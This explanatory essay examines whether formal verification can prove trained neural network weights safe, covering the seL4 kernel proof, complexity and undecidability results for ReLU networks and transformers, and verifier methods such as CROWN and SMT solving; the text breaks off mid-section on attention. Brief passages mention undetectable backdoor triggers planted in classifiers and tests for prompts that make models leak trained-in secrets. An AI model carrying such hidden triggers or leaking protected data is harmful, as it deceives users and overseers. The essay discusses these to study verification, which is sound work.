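# Can formal verification prove that trained neural network weights are safe?

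## What it means to prove a property of a program and of a network

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Engineers use it on chip designs, compilers and operating systems, mostly where a fault would kill people or cost a great deal of money. People designed those systems, often expecting that someone would have to prove things about them.

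Neural networks, the systems behind today's language models, are made differently. A network's behavior depends on its weights (also called parameters), which are numbers set by an automatic training procedure. A large language model has many billions of them, and nobody can yet fully explain what they do together. Researchers disagree about whether a proof could ever show that a network is safe, and much of the disagreement is about what such a proof requires. It is easier to prove properties of ordinary programs.

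### Specifications, tests and proofs

A specification is a precise statement of the inputs considered and of what must hold for the outputs. Take a function in the programming language C that returns the absolute value of a whole number:

```
int absolute(int x) {
    if (x >= 0) return x;
    else return -x;
}
```

One specification for an absolute-value function is that the result is not negative for any 32-bit integer x. A tester would try 5, 0 and −3, get 5, 0 and 3, and probably move on. But a 32-bit integer has about 4.3 billion possible values, so even a million random tests would cover only about one in 4,300 of them.

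A proof covers every input by following the two branches of the code. If x is at least zero, the function returns x, so the result is not negative. If x is below zero, the function returns −x, which is positive for every value except one. The 32-bit integers run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest of them has no positive counterpart. The proof attempt fails at this step and yields a counterexample, an input for which the property is false. The engineer can exclude that value from the specification or change the code to handle it, and the proof then succeeds either way. A million random tests would have had about one chance in 4,300 of finding the fault.

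Most programs also contain loops, which may run any number of times, so a proof cannot check each pass separately. Instead, it uses an invariant, which is a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after each pass. For example, if a loop adds up a list of non-negative numbers, one invariant is that the running total is not negative. In large programs, invariants also describe the state of memory between operations, and much of the work is finding and proving them.

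With a proof assistant, a person supplies the main steps of a proof and the software checks them. An automatic verifier searches for the whole proof itself. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves a true property or finds a counterexample. A tool that answers "don't know" to every question is sound but useless. A safety argument still needs a sound verifier, because an unsound one can mislead its user, which is worse than the time wasted when an incomplete verifier finds no answer. No verifier can be both sound and complete for all programs, which follows from Alan Turing's 1936 work on what computers cannot decide.

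The yearly Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) builds this priority into its scoring. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that a correct proof earns 2 points, a false alarm loses 16 and a wrong proof loses 32. In the 2026 round, the organisers ran 74 automatic verifiers on a pool of 38,133 C and Java tasks. In the category for checking whether a program can ever reach a forbidden function, the best tool solved 8,053 of 14,375 tasks, with at most 15 minutes of processor time for each. The overall winner for C gave ten wrong answers, including three wrong proofs, across 36,402 tasks.

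### One large success: the seL4 kernel

People have had to do much of the proving themselves to get stronger results on bigger programs. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. A microkernel keeps that part as small as possible and moves the rest, such as device drivers, into ordinary programs.

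*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports a machine-checked proof that the C code of the seL4 kernel does what its specification describes. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler. The proof covers the C except for about 1,200 lines of start-up code.

The proof connects three descriptions of the same kernel. The most abstract one states what each operation does but not how. For scheduling, it requires only that the kernel pick some program that is ready to run, or else idle. The second description specifies the method, including queues and priorities, and the third is the C code. The team then proved refinement between neighbouring levels, meaning that for every step the more detailed version can take, the more abstract version allows a matching step. For a broad class of properties, proving that one holds for the abstract description therefore proves that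 it holds for the C code too. The model allows user programs to do anything, so the theorem covers buggy and malicious ones. Given the team's assumptions, the kernel never crashes, never uses an invalid pointer and always returns from a call.

Proving the kernel correct took far more work than writing it. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports 2.2 person-years for the kernel and 20.5 for the correctness proof. About 9 of the 20.5 went into general tools and libraries, and about 11 into seL4 itself. The 2009 proof ran to 200,000 lines, including libraries and generated parts, or roughly 23 lines for every line of C. It contains more than 150 invariants, which took 80% of the effort in the larger of the two refinement stages. The team expected the proof of a similar kernel to take only about 6 person-years, now that the tools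 exist.

Student projects and a port to another type of processor had uncovered 16 defects in the kernel's C code before verification began in earnest. Verification then found another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, and plenty could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

The team changed the kernel a great deal to suit the proof, which is the most telling fact for the comparison with neural networks. The programmers gave up several features of C, including "goto" and calls through function pointers. They ran the kernel with interrupts mostly switched off, because a proof has to consider everything that an interruption might change. The first refinement stage led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, of which only about half had to do with bugs and the rest made verification more convenient. The second stage led to 54 changes to the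 code, also to make verification more convenient.

Later changes to the code also require proof work. Adding a simple system call took a day of programming and less than a week of proof repair. Another addition was less than 5% of the code but broke invariants throughout the kernel, and re-verification took about a person-year.

The theorem also depends on assumptions. In 2009 the team assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. By 2014 they had removed the compiler from that list by proving that the compiled binary matches the C code. The value of the proof also depends on the specification. Klein and colleagues grant a cynic's objection that such a proof only shows the code to have the same bugs as the specification, but they reply that the abstract specification is a third the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts, so people can inspect it and reason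 about it. I think that is a fair reply for a kernel, where engineers can say what each call should do.

The proof has kept growing with the kernel. In *The seL4 Verification Journey*, Andronick (2022) counted more than a million lines of machine-checked proof. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) still calls the breadth and depth of the kernel's verification unrivalled. He is one of the kernel's creators, but the claim is hard to fault. Such verification remains rare partly because conventional kernels are so large. Heiser notes that they keep drivers and file systems inside the privileged part and are typically about a thousand times larger than a microkernel.

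### What a neural network computes

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to each sum. A neuron is one such sum together with the function applied to it. A common choice of function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without ReLU or another nonlinear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single multiplication, and the network could represent only straight-line relationships.

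Nearly all current language models are transformers. Ordinary software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network represents each token as a list of numbers. The transformer's layers then alternate between two operations, attention and a feed-forward step. Attention lets each position in the text draw on the numbers at earlier positions, in proportions that the network computes from the text. The feed-forward step processes each position separately, applying weights, then a function like ReLU, then more weights.

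The network outputs a score z_i for each token i in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into next-token probabilities, where the probability of token i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. A small program around the network picks the next token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Each run gives probabilities for only one next token, so a response of 500 tokens takes 500 runs, and a statement about the whole response must cover all of those runs and the random choices between them.

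Testing every input is out of the question here. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 different prompts of just ten tokens.

### A network with two neurons

The smallest useful example has one input, two neurons and one output:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Its input weights are 1 and −1, and its output weights are both 1. For x = 0.4, the neurons output 0.4 and 0, which sum to 0.4. For x = −0.7, they output 0 and 0.7, which sum to 0.7. The network computes |x|, as the C code above does, but for all real numbers instead of only integers.

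Here is a property to prove: for every x between −1 and 1, f(x) is at most 1.5. If x is at least zero, the second neuron gives 0, so f(x) = x, which is at most 1. If x is below zero, the first neuron gives 0, so f(x) = −x, which is again at most 1. Both cases stay below 1.5, and that completes the proof. It has the same shape as the proof about the C function, except that the cases now come from which neurons are active and not from an "if" that somebody wrote. (Verifiers for larger networks usually begin by computing limits on what each neuron can output, and split into cases only where those limits are too loose.)

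Training would be unlikely to produce such tidy weights. It might instead produce input weights of 1.37 and −0.82 and output weights of 0.73 and 1.22. The network then computes 1.0001x for positive x and −1.0004x for negative x. A specification that requires exactly |x| is now false. The bound of 1.5 still holds, by the same two cases, with a largest value of 1.0004. So a property can still be proved for untidy weights if it allows some deviation from the exact values.

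### Source code and weight files

A file of weights is as exact as a C program. Together with the rules for the arithmetic, and ignoring the rounding that real hardware adds, it defines a single function, so it is possible in principle to prove properties of a network. In some respects a network is simpler than a kernel. One run involves no pointers, interrupts or loops of unknown length, while much of the seL4 effort went into invariants that were largely about matters such as which objects in memory refer to which.

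The weight file contains nothing that a proof could follow. Source code, by contrast, is divided into functions, and the seL4 proof follows those divisions, so each part has its own conditions to establish and its own conditions to rely on. Types specify what kind of value each variable may hold, and loop conditions specify when a loop stops and what is true when it does. Programmers also write assertions, which state that something must hold at a given point in the code. Klein and colleagues found assertions useful even in a kernel they were about to verify, because they convey what the designer knows about an important invariant.

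A network's designers choose some of its structure, such as the number of layers and the size of each, but within that structure there are only grids of numbers. Even the position and size of a weight mean little by themselves. In the two-neuron network, swapping the neurons, or doubling a neuron's incoming weight and halving its outgoing one, would leave the function unchanged. A reader can still easily understand a network that small, but nobody has a list of parts to start from when there are billions of weights.

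The software that runs the network is ordinary code and fairly short, and it is worth verifying. But the proof would show only that the software correctly computes whatever function the weights define, so it would hold equally for a harmless model and a dangerous one.

The weights are like this because training starts from random numbers, then repeatedly measures the network's error on a batch of examples and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Unconstrained training optimises only performance, with nothing added to make the result easier to prove things about. Performance can include good behaviour. A developer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is still doing unconstrained training if the procedure only rewards refusals on the training examples and does nothing to make it easier to prove that the model will refuse other dangerous prompts. The seL4 programmers could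 rewrite a function when its proof got stuck, but someone who receives a network after unconstrained training has to take the weights as they are or change them and risk changing what the network can do.

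## The view that trained weights are too large and unstructured to prove safe

The simplest objection to proving anything about a language model's weights is that there are too many of them. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the Python testing tool Hypothesis, raised this objection in a 2024 talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. His first argument was that even a very small model, with only a few billion parameters, is "wildly larger than formal verification tools can usefully verify".

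He was speaking for himself. He supports formal methods as part of a portfolio of approaches, but criticizes papers that promise too much. He also raised objections about floating-point arithmetic, models of the outside world, and whether verified software can compete with machine learning, but the argument from size doesn't depend on them.

Size alone does not make a network hard to verify. A network with ten billion weights, all of them zero, is easy to verify because it gives the same output for every input. Trained weights are hard to verify because nobody has invariants for them like those the seL4 team had for its kernel, so a verifier has to split the problem into cases instead.

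The two-neuron network that computes |x| needed only two cases, but the cases multiply as neurons are added. If a verifier fixes each ReLU as either active (it passes its input on) or inactive (it outputs zero), the whole network becomes linear, and a computer can check a linear property of it quickly. But n ReLUs have 2^n combinations of these states. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which makes about 2 × 10^90 combinations.

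A better method might avoid most of these. *Reluplex* also proves that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which is the main reason to doubt that any method can do so for every network.

### Turning a logical formula into a network

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the question. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

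A standard NP-complete question is 3-SAT. It starts from a formula made of clauses, each of which joins three variables (or their negations) with "or", and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause at once. Here is a small example:

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)

Katz and colleagues showed how to turn any such formula into a network, so that a question about the network answers the question about the formula. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not a" becomes 1 − a. Each clause becomes one ReLU and a subtraction:

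y₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

y₂ = 1 − ReLU(1 − (1 − a) − (1 − b) − c)

If a, b and c are all 0, the ReLU in the first line receives 1 and y₁ is 0, so the clause fails. If exactly one of them is 1, the ReLU receives 0 and y₁ is 1. If two or three of them are 1, the ReLU receives a negative number and outputs 0, so y₁ is still 1. This last case is why the ReLU is needed, since a plain sum of a, b and c would give 2 or 3 instead of 1.

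The network's output is y = y₁ + y₂, and the question is whether any input makes y equal to 2. Setting a to 1 and b and c to 0 does. Setting all three to 0 gives 1 because the first clause fails, and setting a and b to 1 and c to 0 also gives 1 because the second clause fails. If 2 is a forbidden output, a proof that the network never produces it would also prove that no assignment satisfies the formula.

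This leaves a gap because the network's inputs can be any real numbers, including fractions. If every variable is ½, every negated variable is also ½, so each clause adds up to 1.5 and each clause neuron's output indicates that its clause is satisfied. This happens for every formula, even a contradictory one, so the network needs an extra output for each input to rule out values other than 0 and 1.

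The extra output in the 2017 paper does not work. For a small number ε it computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) and requires a result between 0 and ε, which was supposed to force x to lie within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that values in the middle pass as well. With ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, for example, both terms are 0. They replaced it with

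ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

and required the result to be exactly 0. This is the |x| network again, shifted so that it measures the distance from ½. The result is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and at no other value (at ½ it is −½). With one such output for each of a, b and c, some input meets all the requirements exactly when the formula has a solution. (Katz and colleagues repaired the flaw in another way in an extended version of their article.)

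Sälzer and Lange also repaired the proof of the other half of the theorem, that the problem belongs to NP. The original argument was to guess an input and run the network on it, but nobody had shown that a suitable input can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are active and then solve the remaining linear problem. Verification therefore takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many weights there are. This means the number of parameters, which people usually quote, is not quite the right measure of difficulty.

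Simpler networks do not escape the theorem. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard (at least as hard as everything in NP) for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It also stays NP-hard if every weight is zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. In the one-layer version, the example formula fits into eight neurons. With inputs between 0 and 1, the network computes

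|a − ½| + |b − ½| + |c − ½| − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) − ReLU(a + b − c − 1)

where each absolute value takes two neurons. The output reaches 1.5 only if all three inputs are 0 or 1 and both clauses hold. So the hard question can look entirely innocent: does this one number always stay below 1.5?

### What changes with transformers

Transformers take texts of varying length as input. A verifier's basic task is to determine whether any text makes a given transformer answer "yes", which might stand for some forbidden behaviour. The difficulty of this task depends on the arithmetic the transformer uses and on how long the texts may be.

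The most discouraging results are for idealised transformers, which can read texts of any length and use numbers as precise as the text requires. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied encoders, which are transformers that read a whole text and classify it. They proved that whether an encoder accepts any text at all is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers the question correctly for every encoder. For any puzzle in which tiles must match their neighbours, they constructed a four-layer encoder that accepts a text exactly when it spells out a correct tiling. No algorithm can decide which of these puzzles have solutions, so none can decide which of these encoders accept anything. The problem remains undecidable even if the number of bits used for each number can grow only with the logarithm of the text's length.

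Their encoders use a simplified attention that looks only at the highest-scoring positions, and they left open whether the same limit applies to the softmax attention of real models. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that it does, even for transformers with only two attention layers and no information about word order. Such a transformer can count how often each token occurs and test whether the counts satisfy a polynomial equation. Deciding whether it accepts at least one text then means deciding whether the equation has a solution in whole numbers, and mathematicians have known for decades that no algorithm can do that in general.

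The question is decidable on real hardware because each number has a fixed number of bits. Sälzer and colleagues (2024) explain why for transformers whose information about word positions repeats after a while. With so few distinct values, attention cannot distinguish all long texts, so any sufficiently long text that the encoder accepts contains stretches that can be removed without changing the answer. A search therefore only has to cover texts up to a certain length, but that length is exponential in the size of the encoder. If the encoder can use arbitrary information about positions, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time method can solve it, and this conclusion does not depend on any unproved assumption.

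*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that the problem is harder under a different model of attention, in which each position picks out exactly one other and may look only at earlier or only at later ones. Such a transformer can count up to 2^(2^N) while its size grows only polynomially with N. The shortest text it accepts can be about that long, and under standard assumptions no algorithm can decide in less than doubly exponential time whether it accepts any text at all. The result also holds at fixed precision if the order of the arithmetic operations is fixed. For N = 10 the count is already about 10^308, so no one could ever give a chatbot a text that long.

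It is therefore more realistic to limit the prompt's length. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange showed that the question is then decidable for every kind of encoder whose output a computer can calculate, and NP-complete when its difficulty is measured against the length allowed. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, studied whether any prompt in a stated set makes a model reveal protected information, which is closer to what a company might want to know. Certifying that no prompt in the set does so is co-NP-complete. If someone supplies a leaking prompt, it is easy to check, but if no such prompt exists, there may be no easily checked evidence of that.

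Even a brilliant mathematician or AI system may never find short proofs for some leak-free models, because such proofs probably don't exist. Unless NP and co-NP are equal, which few experts expect, no proof format gives every leak-free model a certificate that is both short and quick to check.

Feng and Stiller obtain this hardness with only two attention layers that range over the whole text, each with one head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer). Random sampling of tokens can make verification harder still. To prove that no prompt leaks with a probability above some threshold, a verifier may have to count, even for a single prompt, how many of the possible random choices end in a leak. But Feng and Stiller also found a class of transformers that can be certified in polynomial time. In these, each position uses a short stretch of nearby text before a single head combines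 everything, and the model always picks the higher-scoring of two possible outputs. So how hard certification is depends a good deal on how the network is organised.

### Does the halting problem make proof impossible?

Some people have drawn the much stronger conclusion from undecidability that nobody can ever guarantee that an advanced AI system is safe. Alfonseca and colleagues argued for this in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, building on a theorem from 1953. Henry Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

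No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it is safe. For any program P that does nothing unsafe, we can write a new program that runs P and then does something unsafe. The new program is unsafe exactly if P eventually stops. A procedure that always recognised unsafe programs could therefore decide which programs stop, and Turing proved that no procedure can.

In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge argues mainly that Rice's theorem concerns a single method for all programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this objection and assumed that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as part of its own operation, but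 CSER answers that engineers could build one that does not.

The seL4 proof suggests another answer, since it holds no matter which programs the kernel runs. The theorem covers only what the kernel allows those programs to do.

I find CSER's reply convincing against the claim of impossibility, but part of it does not apply to trained weights. CSER points out that people can write code to be transparent and easier to verify, but nothing in unconstrained training pushes weights to be either. CSER also grants that complex systems may remain unpredictable in practice.

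A deployed language model is much more limited than the programs in Turing's proof. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves that transformers can carry out any computation that a computer can, but the transformers in that theorem can write unlimited intermediate text before they answer. A deployed model has fixed weights, a fixed number of bits for each value, and a maximum length for both prompt and response, so it computes a finite function once the random choices in sampling are included as inputs. A program could settle any checkable property of that function by running the model on every prompt with every sequence of random choices, and the record of those runs would be a proof.

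Testing every prompt is sensible when the set is small enough. Feng and Stiller trained secrets into models and then ran complete sets of 4,096 prompts on them. In 30 cases, the model leaked its secret on at least one prompt. Testing only 256 random prompts from each set would be expected to miss every leak in about 41% of those cases. With a full vocabulary, however, even the ten-token prompts are too numerous to run. The obstacle is the amount of computation required, not the halting problem.

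Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove a different kind of impossibility. They show that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) all at once, a result that depends heavily on how they define those terms. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It counts as AGI only if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

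In its simplest form, the proof takes a system A that checks whether programs always stop, and builds a program that runs A on the program's own code. If A outputs "yes", the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops at once. A safe A cannot output "yes", because that would be false. The program therefore stops, and anyone who trusts A can prove this by the same reasoning, so a human can solve a problem that A cannot.

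"Safe" here means roughly what "sound" means for a verifier, and has little to do with whether a system causes harm. The theorem assumes that A is safe and derives what A must then leave unanswered. It doesn't limit what somebody else could prove about A's weights. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that looser definitions, which might well be good enough in practice, could allow all three properties together.

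### Hard in the worst case

The complexity results are therefore the only serious theoretical support left for the argument from size. They describe the hardest networks of each kind, which are hard to verify because someone constructed their weights to encode a formula or a puzzle. None of these proofs shows that training produces similar networks.

Given their theorem, Katz and colleagues expected poor performance in the worst case, but they compared the problem to 3-SAT, where solvers often do well on formulas that come up in practice. Their verifier could ignore many of the ReLUs, and it proved several properties of the collision-avoidance networks despite the 2 × 10^90 combinations. One property was that the network always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away. The |x| network shows how a verifier can ignore some ReLUs. If the specification covers only inputs between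 0.2 and 1, the second neuron is never active, so there is just one case to check.

The theorems also apply only to verifiers that are both sound and complete, as Sälzer and colleagues note in their 2024 paper. A sound verifier that sometimes returns "don't know" can be fast on every network, and it is still useful if it settles the property someone cares about.

Defenders of the argument from size can reasonably reply that, although worst-case theorems do not show that a trained language model is hard to verify, they imply that an easy one must have some special structure that a proof can use, and unconstrained training does not optimize for that structure. Some people may also want a network to be hard to check. Feng and Stiller cite cryptographic work showing that, under standard assumptions, someone can plant a hidden trigger in a classifier that no efficient test will detect. A buyer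 who receives weights from a stranger therefore cannot assume that they are a typical product of training.

How hard it is to verify ordinary trained networks is an empirical question, and the evidence so far partly supports the sceptics. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), who organise the field's main contest, write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that neural network verification "remains an open problem" despite years of effort. But Hatfield-Dodds was describing what the tools of 2024 could usefully do, and his view could turn out to be wrong if the tools improve.

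## The view that specialised network verifiers can do it

Researchers who build verifiers for neural networks accept the worst-case theorems, but they expect trained networks to be easier to verify than networks built to encode a logic puzzle. They write tools that exploit whatever makes trained networks easier. How far these tools can go depends on their methods, most of which can be shown on the two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The task is again to prove that f(x) is at most 1.5 for every x between −1 and 1, where its true maximum is 1.

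On real networks, verifiers usually try to prove local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same for all small changes to one given input. For an image classifier, the specification might let every pixel change by up to a small amount ε and require the correct label to keep the highest score. The verifier subtracts a rival label's score from the correct label's score and tries to prove that the difference stays above zero.

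### Interval bounds and linear bounds

Bound propagation bounds the network's values layer by layer, for every input in the set. The simplest version stores a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct, but 2 is more than 1.5, so the verifier returns "don't know".

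Reaching 2 would require x to be 1 for the first neuron and −1 for the second. Interval bounds allow this because they keep a separate range for each neuron, without recording that both depend on the same x. The exaggeration can build up in a deep network. If each layer doubled it, the limits would be about a thousand times too wide after ten layers.

Linear relaxation keeps the link between the neurons. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The graph of ReLU then has a bend at zero, and the straight line that joins its two ends never falls below it:

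ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

For both neurons, l is −1 and u is 1, so ReLU(x) is at most 0.5x + 0.5 and ReLU(−x) is at most −0.5x + 0.5. When the verifier adds these bounds, the x terms cancel and leave an upper bound of 1, which proves the property without checking any cases.

A neuron is unstable if its input can be either positive or negative. If the limits show that the input never changes sign, the neuron is stable and needs no approximation, because its ReLU is a straight line over the whole range.

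CROWN, a method from 2018, applies this idea to whole networks. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes how CROWN works backwards from the output. It replaces each ReLU in the last hidden layer with a straight line, substitutes the weights of the layer below, and repeats this until only the input is left. This gives one linear function of the input that bounds the entire network, and a computer can find its largest or smallest value over a box of inputs almost immediately. CROWN also needs the limits l and u for every neuron, which it can get by treating each neuron as the output.

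Other tools keep track of the link with a zonotope, which describes every value in a layer as a fixed centre plus multiples of shared noise terms, each between −1 and 1. In the small network, x is a noise term e. ReLU(x) becomes 0.5e + 0.25 + 0.25e₁ and ReLU(−x) becomes −0.5e + 0.25 + 0.25e₂, where e₁ and e₂ cover the approximation error at each neuron. The e terms cancel in the sum, which leaves a range from 0 to 1. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) recommends zonotopes as a good compromise between speed and expressiveness. But unstable neurons add new noise terms, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out that limiting the number of terms makes the analysis faster but less precise.

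### Choosing the slopes

The upper line is fixed, but the lower line can be any αz with α between 0 and 1, because all of these lines stay at or below ReLU(z). A bad choice of α can make a bound too loose to be useful.

Suppose we want to prove that f(x) never falls below −0.5. With slope α₁ for the first neuron and α₂ for the second, f(x) is at least α₁x − α₂x. If α₁ is 1 and α₂ is 0, this lower bound is x, which can be as low as −1, so the proof fails. If the slopes are equal, the bound is 0 for every x, which is the true minimum of f.

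A later version called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment used to train networks. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound, so the verifier stays sound even if the search stops early or finds mediocre slopes.

### Splitting into cases

When the bounds are still too loose, the verifier can split the problem. Splitting at x = 0, as in the proof by hand, leaves at most one active neuron in each half, so even interval bounds give a maximum of 1 in both.

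Branch and bound starts by computing a bound. If the bound does not settle the question, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron is active and one where it is inactive. It computes a bound for each case, discards the cases whose bound is good enough, and keeps splitting the others. Once a case has no unstable neurons left, the network is linear there, so the verifier can compute the exact answer.

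Each split doubles the number of cases, and both new cases may still contain all the other unstable neurons, so a verifier can need to check 2^n combinations for n unstable neurons. A network that computes |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ| does have 2^n linear pieces, one for each combination of input signs. Linear bounds can prove an upper limit on that sum without splitting, but if later layers combine the pieces in a way that keeps the bounds loose, the verifier may have to check every piece.

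Stable neurons add nothing to this count, so it depends on the size of the input set as well as the size of the network. As ε grows, more neurons can change sign. A verifier may need few splits when each pixel can change only slightly, but too many to complete when the set includes every image.

The splits also create a technical problem, which β-CROWN solves. Consider the half where x is at least 0, and suppose the verifier needs an upper limit on what the second neuron adds to the output. The line −0.5x + 0.5 is at most 1 over the original range, but it reaches 1 only at x = −1, which the split has ruled out. In this half, x is never negative, so for any β of at least 0 the verifier can add βx and still have a valid upper limit. With β = 0.5 the x terms cancel, and the limit falls from 1 to 0.5. (The true value is 0. The rest of the gap comes from the old limits on −x, which the verifier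 can also recompute.)

Here it would be easier to shrink the range of x to [0, 1]. But in a larger network, a split gives a condition such as x − y ≥ 0, which separate ranges for x and y cannot express. Older verifiers passed these conditions to a linear programming solver, a general tool for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Wang and colleagues prove that β-CROWN with the best slopes and β values gives the same bound as such a solver when the limits on the neurons in between are fixed. It can give a tighter bound if it improves those limits too. Improving them would take a number of variables that grows with the square of the network's width, so the team shares variables among the neurons of each layer.

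The β terms also make the method complete. Plain CROWN cannot detect impossible combinations of splits, so it might never settle those cases. With β terms, the bound for an impossible case can grow without limit during the search, and the verifier can then discard the case.

### Exact solvers

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers prove a property by showing that no counterexample exists. For the small network, where a and b are the neurons' outputs, a solver would search for an x between −1 and 1 that makes a + b greater than 1.5.

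Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues tried on the aircraft networks, first ignores the connection between each ReLU's input and output. It might start with x = 0, a = 1 and b = 1, find that ReLU(0) is not 1, and adjust the values one neuron at a time. If it has to repair the same neuron repeatedly, it splits the problem into two cases, one with that neuron active and one with it inactive. If both neurons are active, x must be 0 and the sum is 0. If one is active, the sum is at most 1, and if neither is active, the sum is 0. No case contains a counterexample, so the property holds.

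Newer SMT-style tools save work by learning from failed cases. Ladner and colleagues describe NeuralSAT, which combines this learning with bounds on the network. Suppose the solver has fixed 40 neurons as active or inactive, reaches a contradiction, and finds that only three of those choices caused it. It records those three as an impossible combination, which rules out one eighth of all cases.

Mixed-integer programming describes each unstable neuron with a switch δ that must be 0 or 1. If z is the neuron's input and y its output, four inequalities are enough:

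y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ uδ

y ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

The inequalities force y to equal z when δ = 1 and to equal 0 when δ = 0. The solver first lets δ be a fraction, and the last two inequalities then give exactly the upper line from linear relaxation. For the small network, this is enough to prove a maximum of 1. If it were not, the solver would branch on the switches, much as branch and bound splits on neurons.

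Cutting planes are extra inequalities that hold for the real network but rule out some of the combinations that the relaxation allows. In the small network, x and −x cannot both be positive, so δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1. Each neuron outputs at most its own δ, so the sum of the outputs is at most 1, instead of the 2 that the simple argument gave. In practice, finding useful cuts takes time and each cut makes the bounds slower to compute, so cuts help only if they avoid enough splits.

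All of these methods are sound if their implementation is correct and the arithmetic is exact. They differ in whether they are complete and in how much computation they need.

| Method | Upper limit on f | Complete? | How the cost grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 2 | No | In proportion to the number of weights |
| CROWN | 1 | No | Polynomially: for a plain network, roughly with the cube of the width and the square of the depth |
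| α-CROWN | 1 | No | As for CROWN, times the number of adjustments to the slopes |
| Linear programming on the relaxed network | 1 | No | Polynomially, but slowly in practice and with little benefit from graphics processors |
| Branch and bound with β-CROWN | 1 | Yes, for ReLU networks | Up to 2^n cases for n unstable neurons |
| SMT solving | Rules out any value above 1.5 | Yes, for ReLU networks | Up to 2^n cases |
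| Mixed-integer programming | 1 | Yes, for ReLU networks | Up to 2^n settings of the switches |
| Cutting planes | 1, with interval bounds | Only as part of a complete search | More work for each bound, but possibly far fewer cases |

The tool α,β-CROWN combines most of these methods. It uses bound propagation with optimised slopes, then branch and bound with β terms, and adds cutting planes to tighten the bounds. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks.

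Branching makes a large difference. On a network with five layers of 100 neurons that recognises handwritten digits, Wang and colleagues verified 16.0% of 1,000 images with CROWN alone, at an average of 0.7 seconds each. With β-CROWN and branching they verified 69.9%, at 102 seconds each, although a mixed-integer solver helped calculate some of the limits. No sound verifier could have exceeded 84.2%, because the network misclassified the other images or an attack found a counterexample. β-CROWN with branching therefore left about 14% of the images undecided, even though the network is tiny by current standards.

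### Why attention is harder

The layers discussed so far multiply uncertain numbers by fixed weights, and a straight line multiplied by a fixed number is still a straight line. Attention multiplies uncertain numbers by each other. For each position in the text, a transformer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies a query by a key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into proportions, and the transformer multiplies the values by these proportions. All of these numbers depend on the input.

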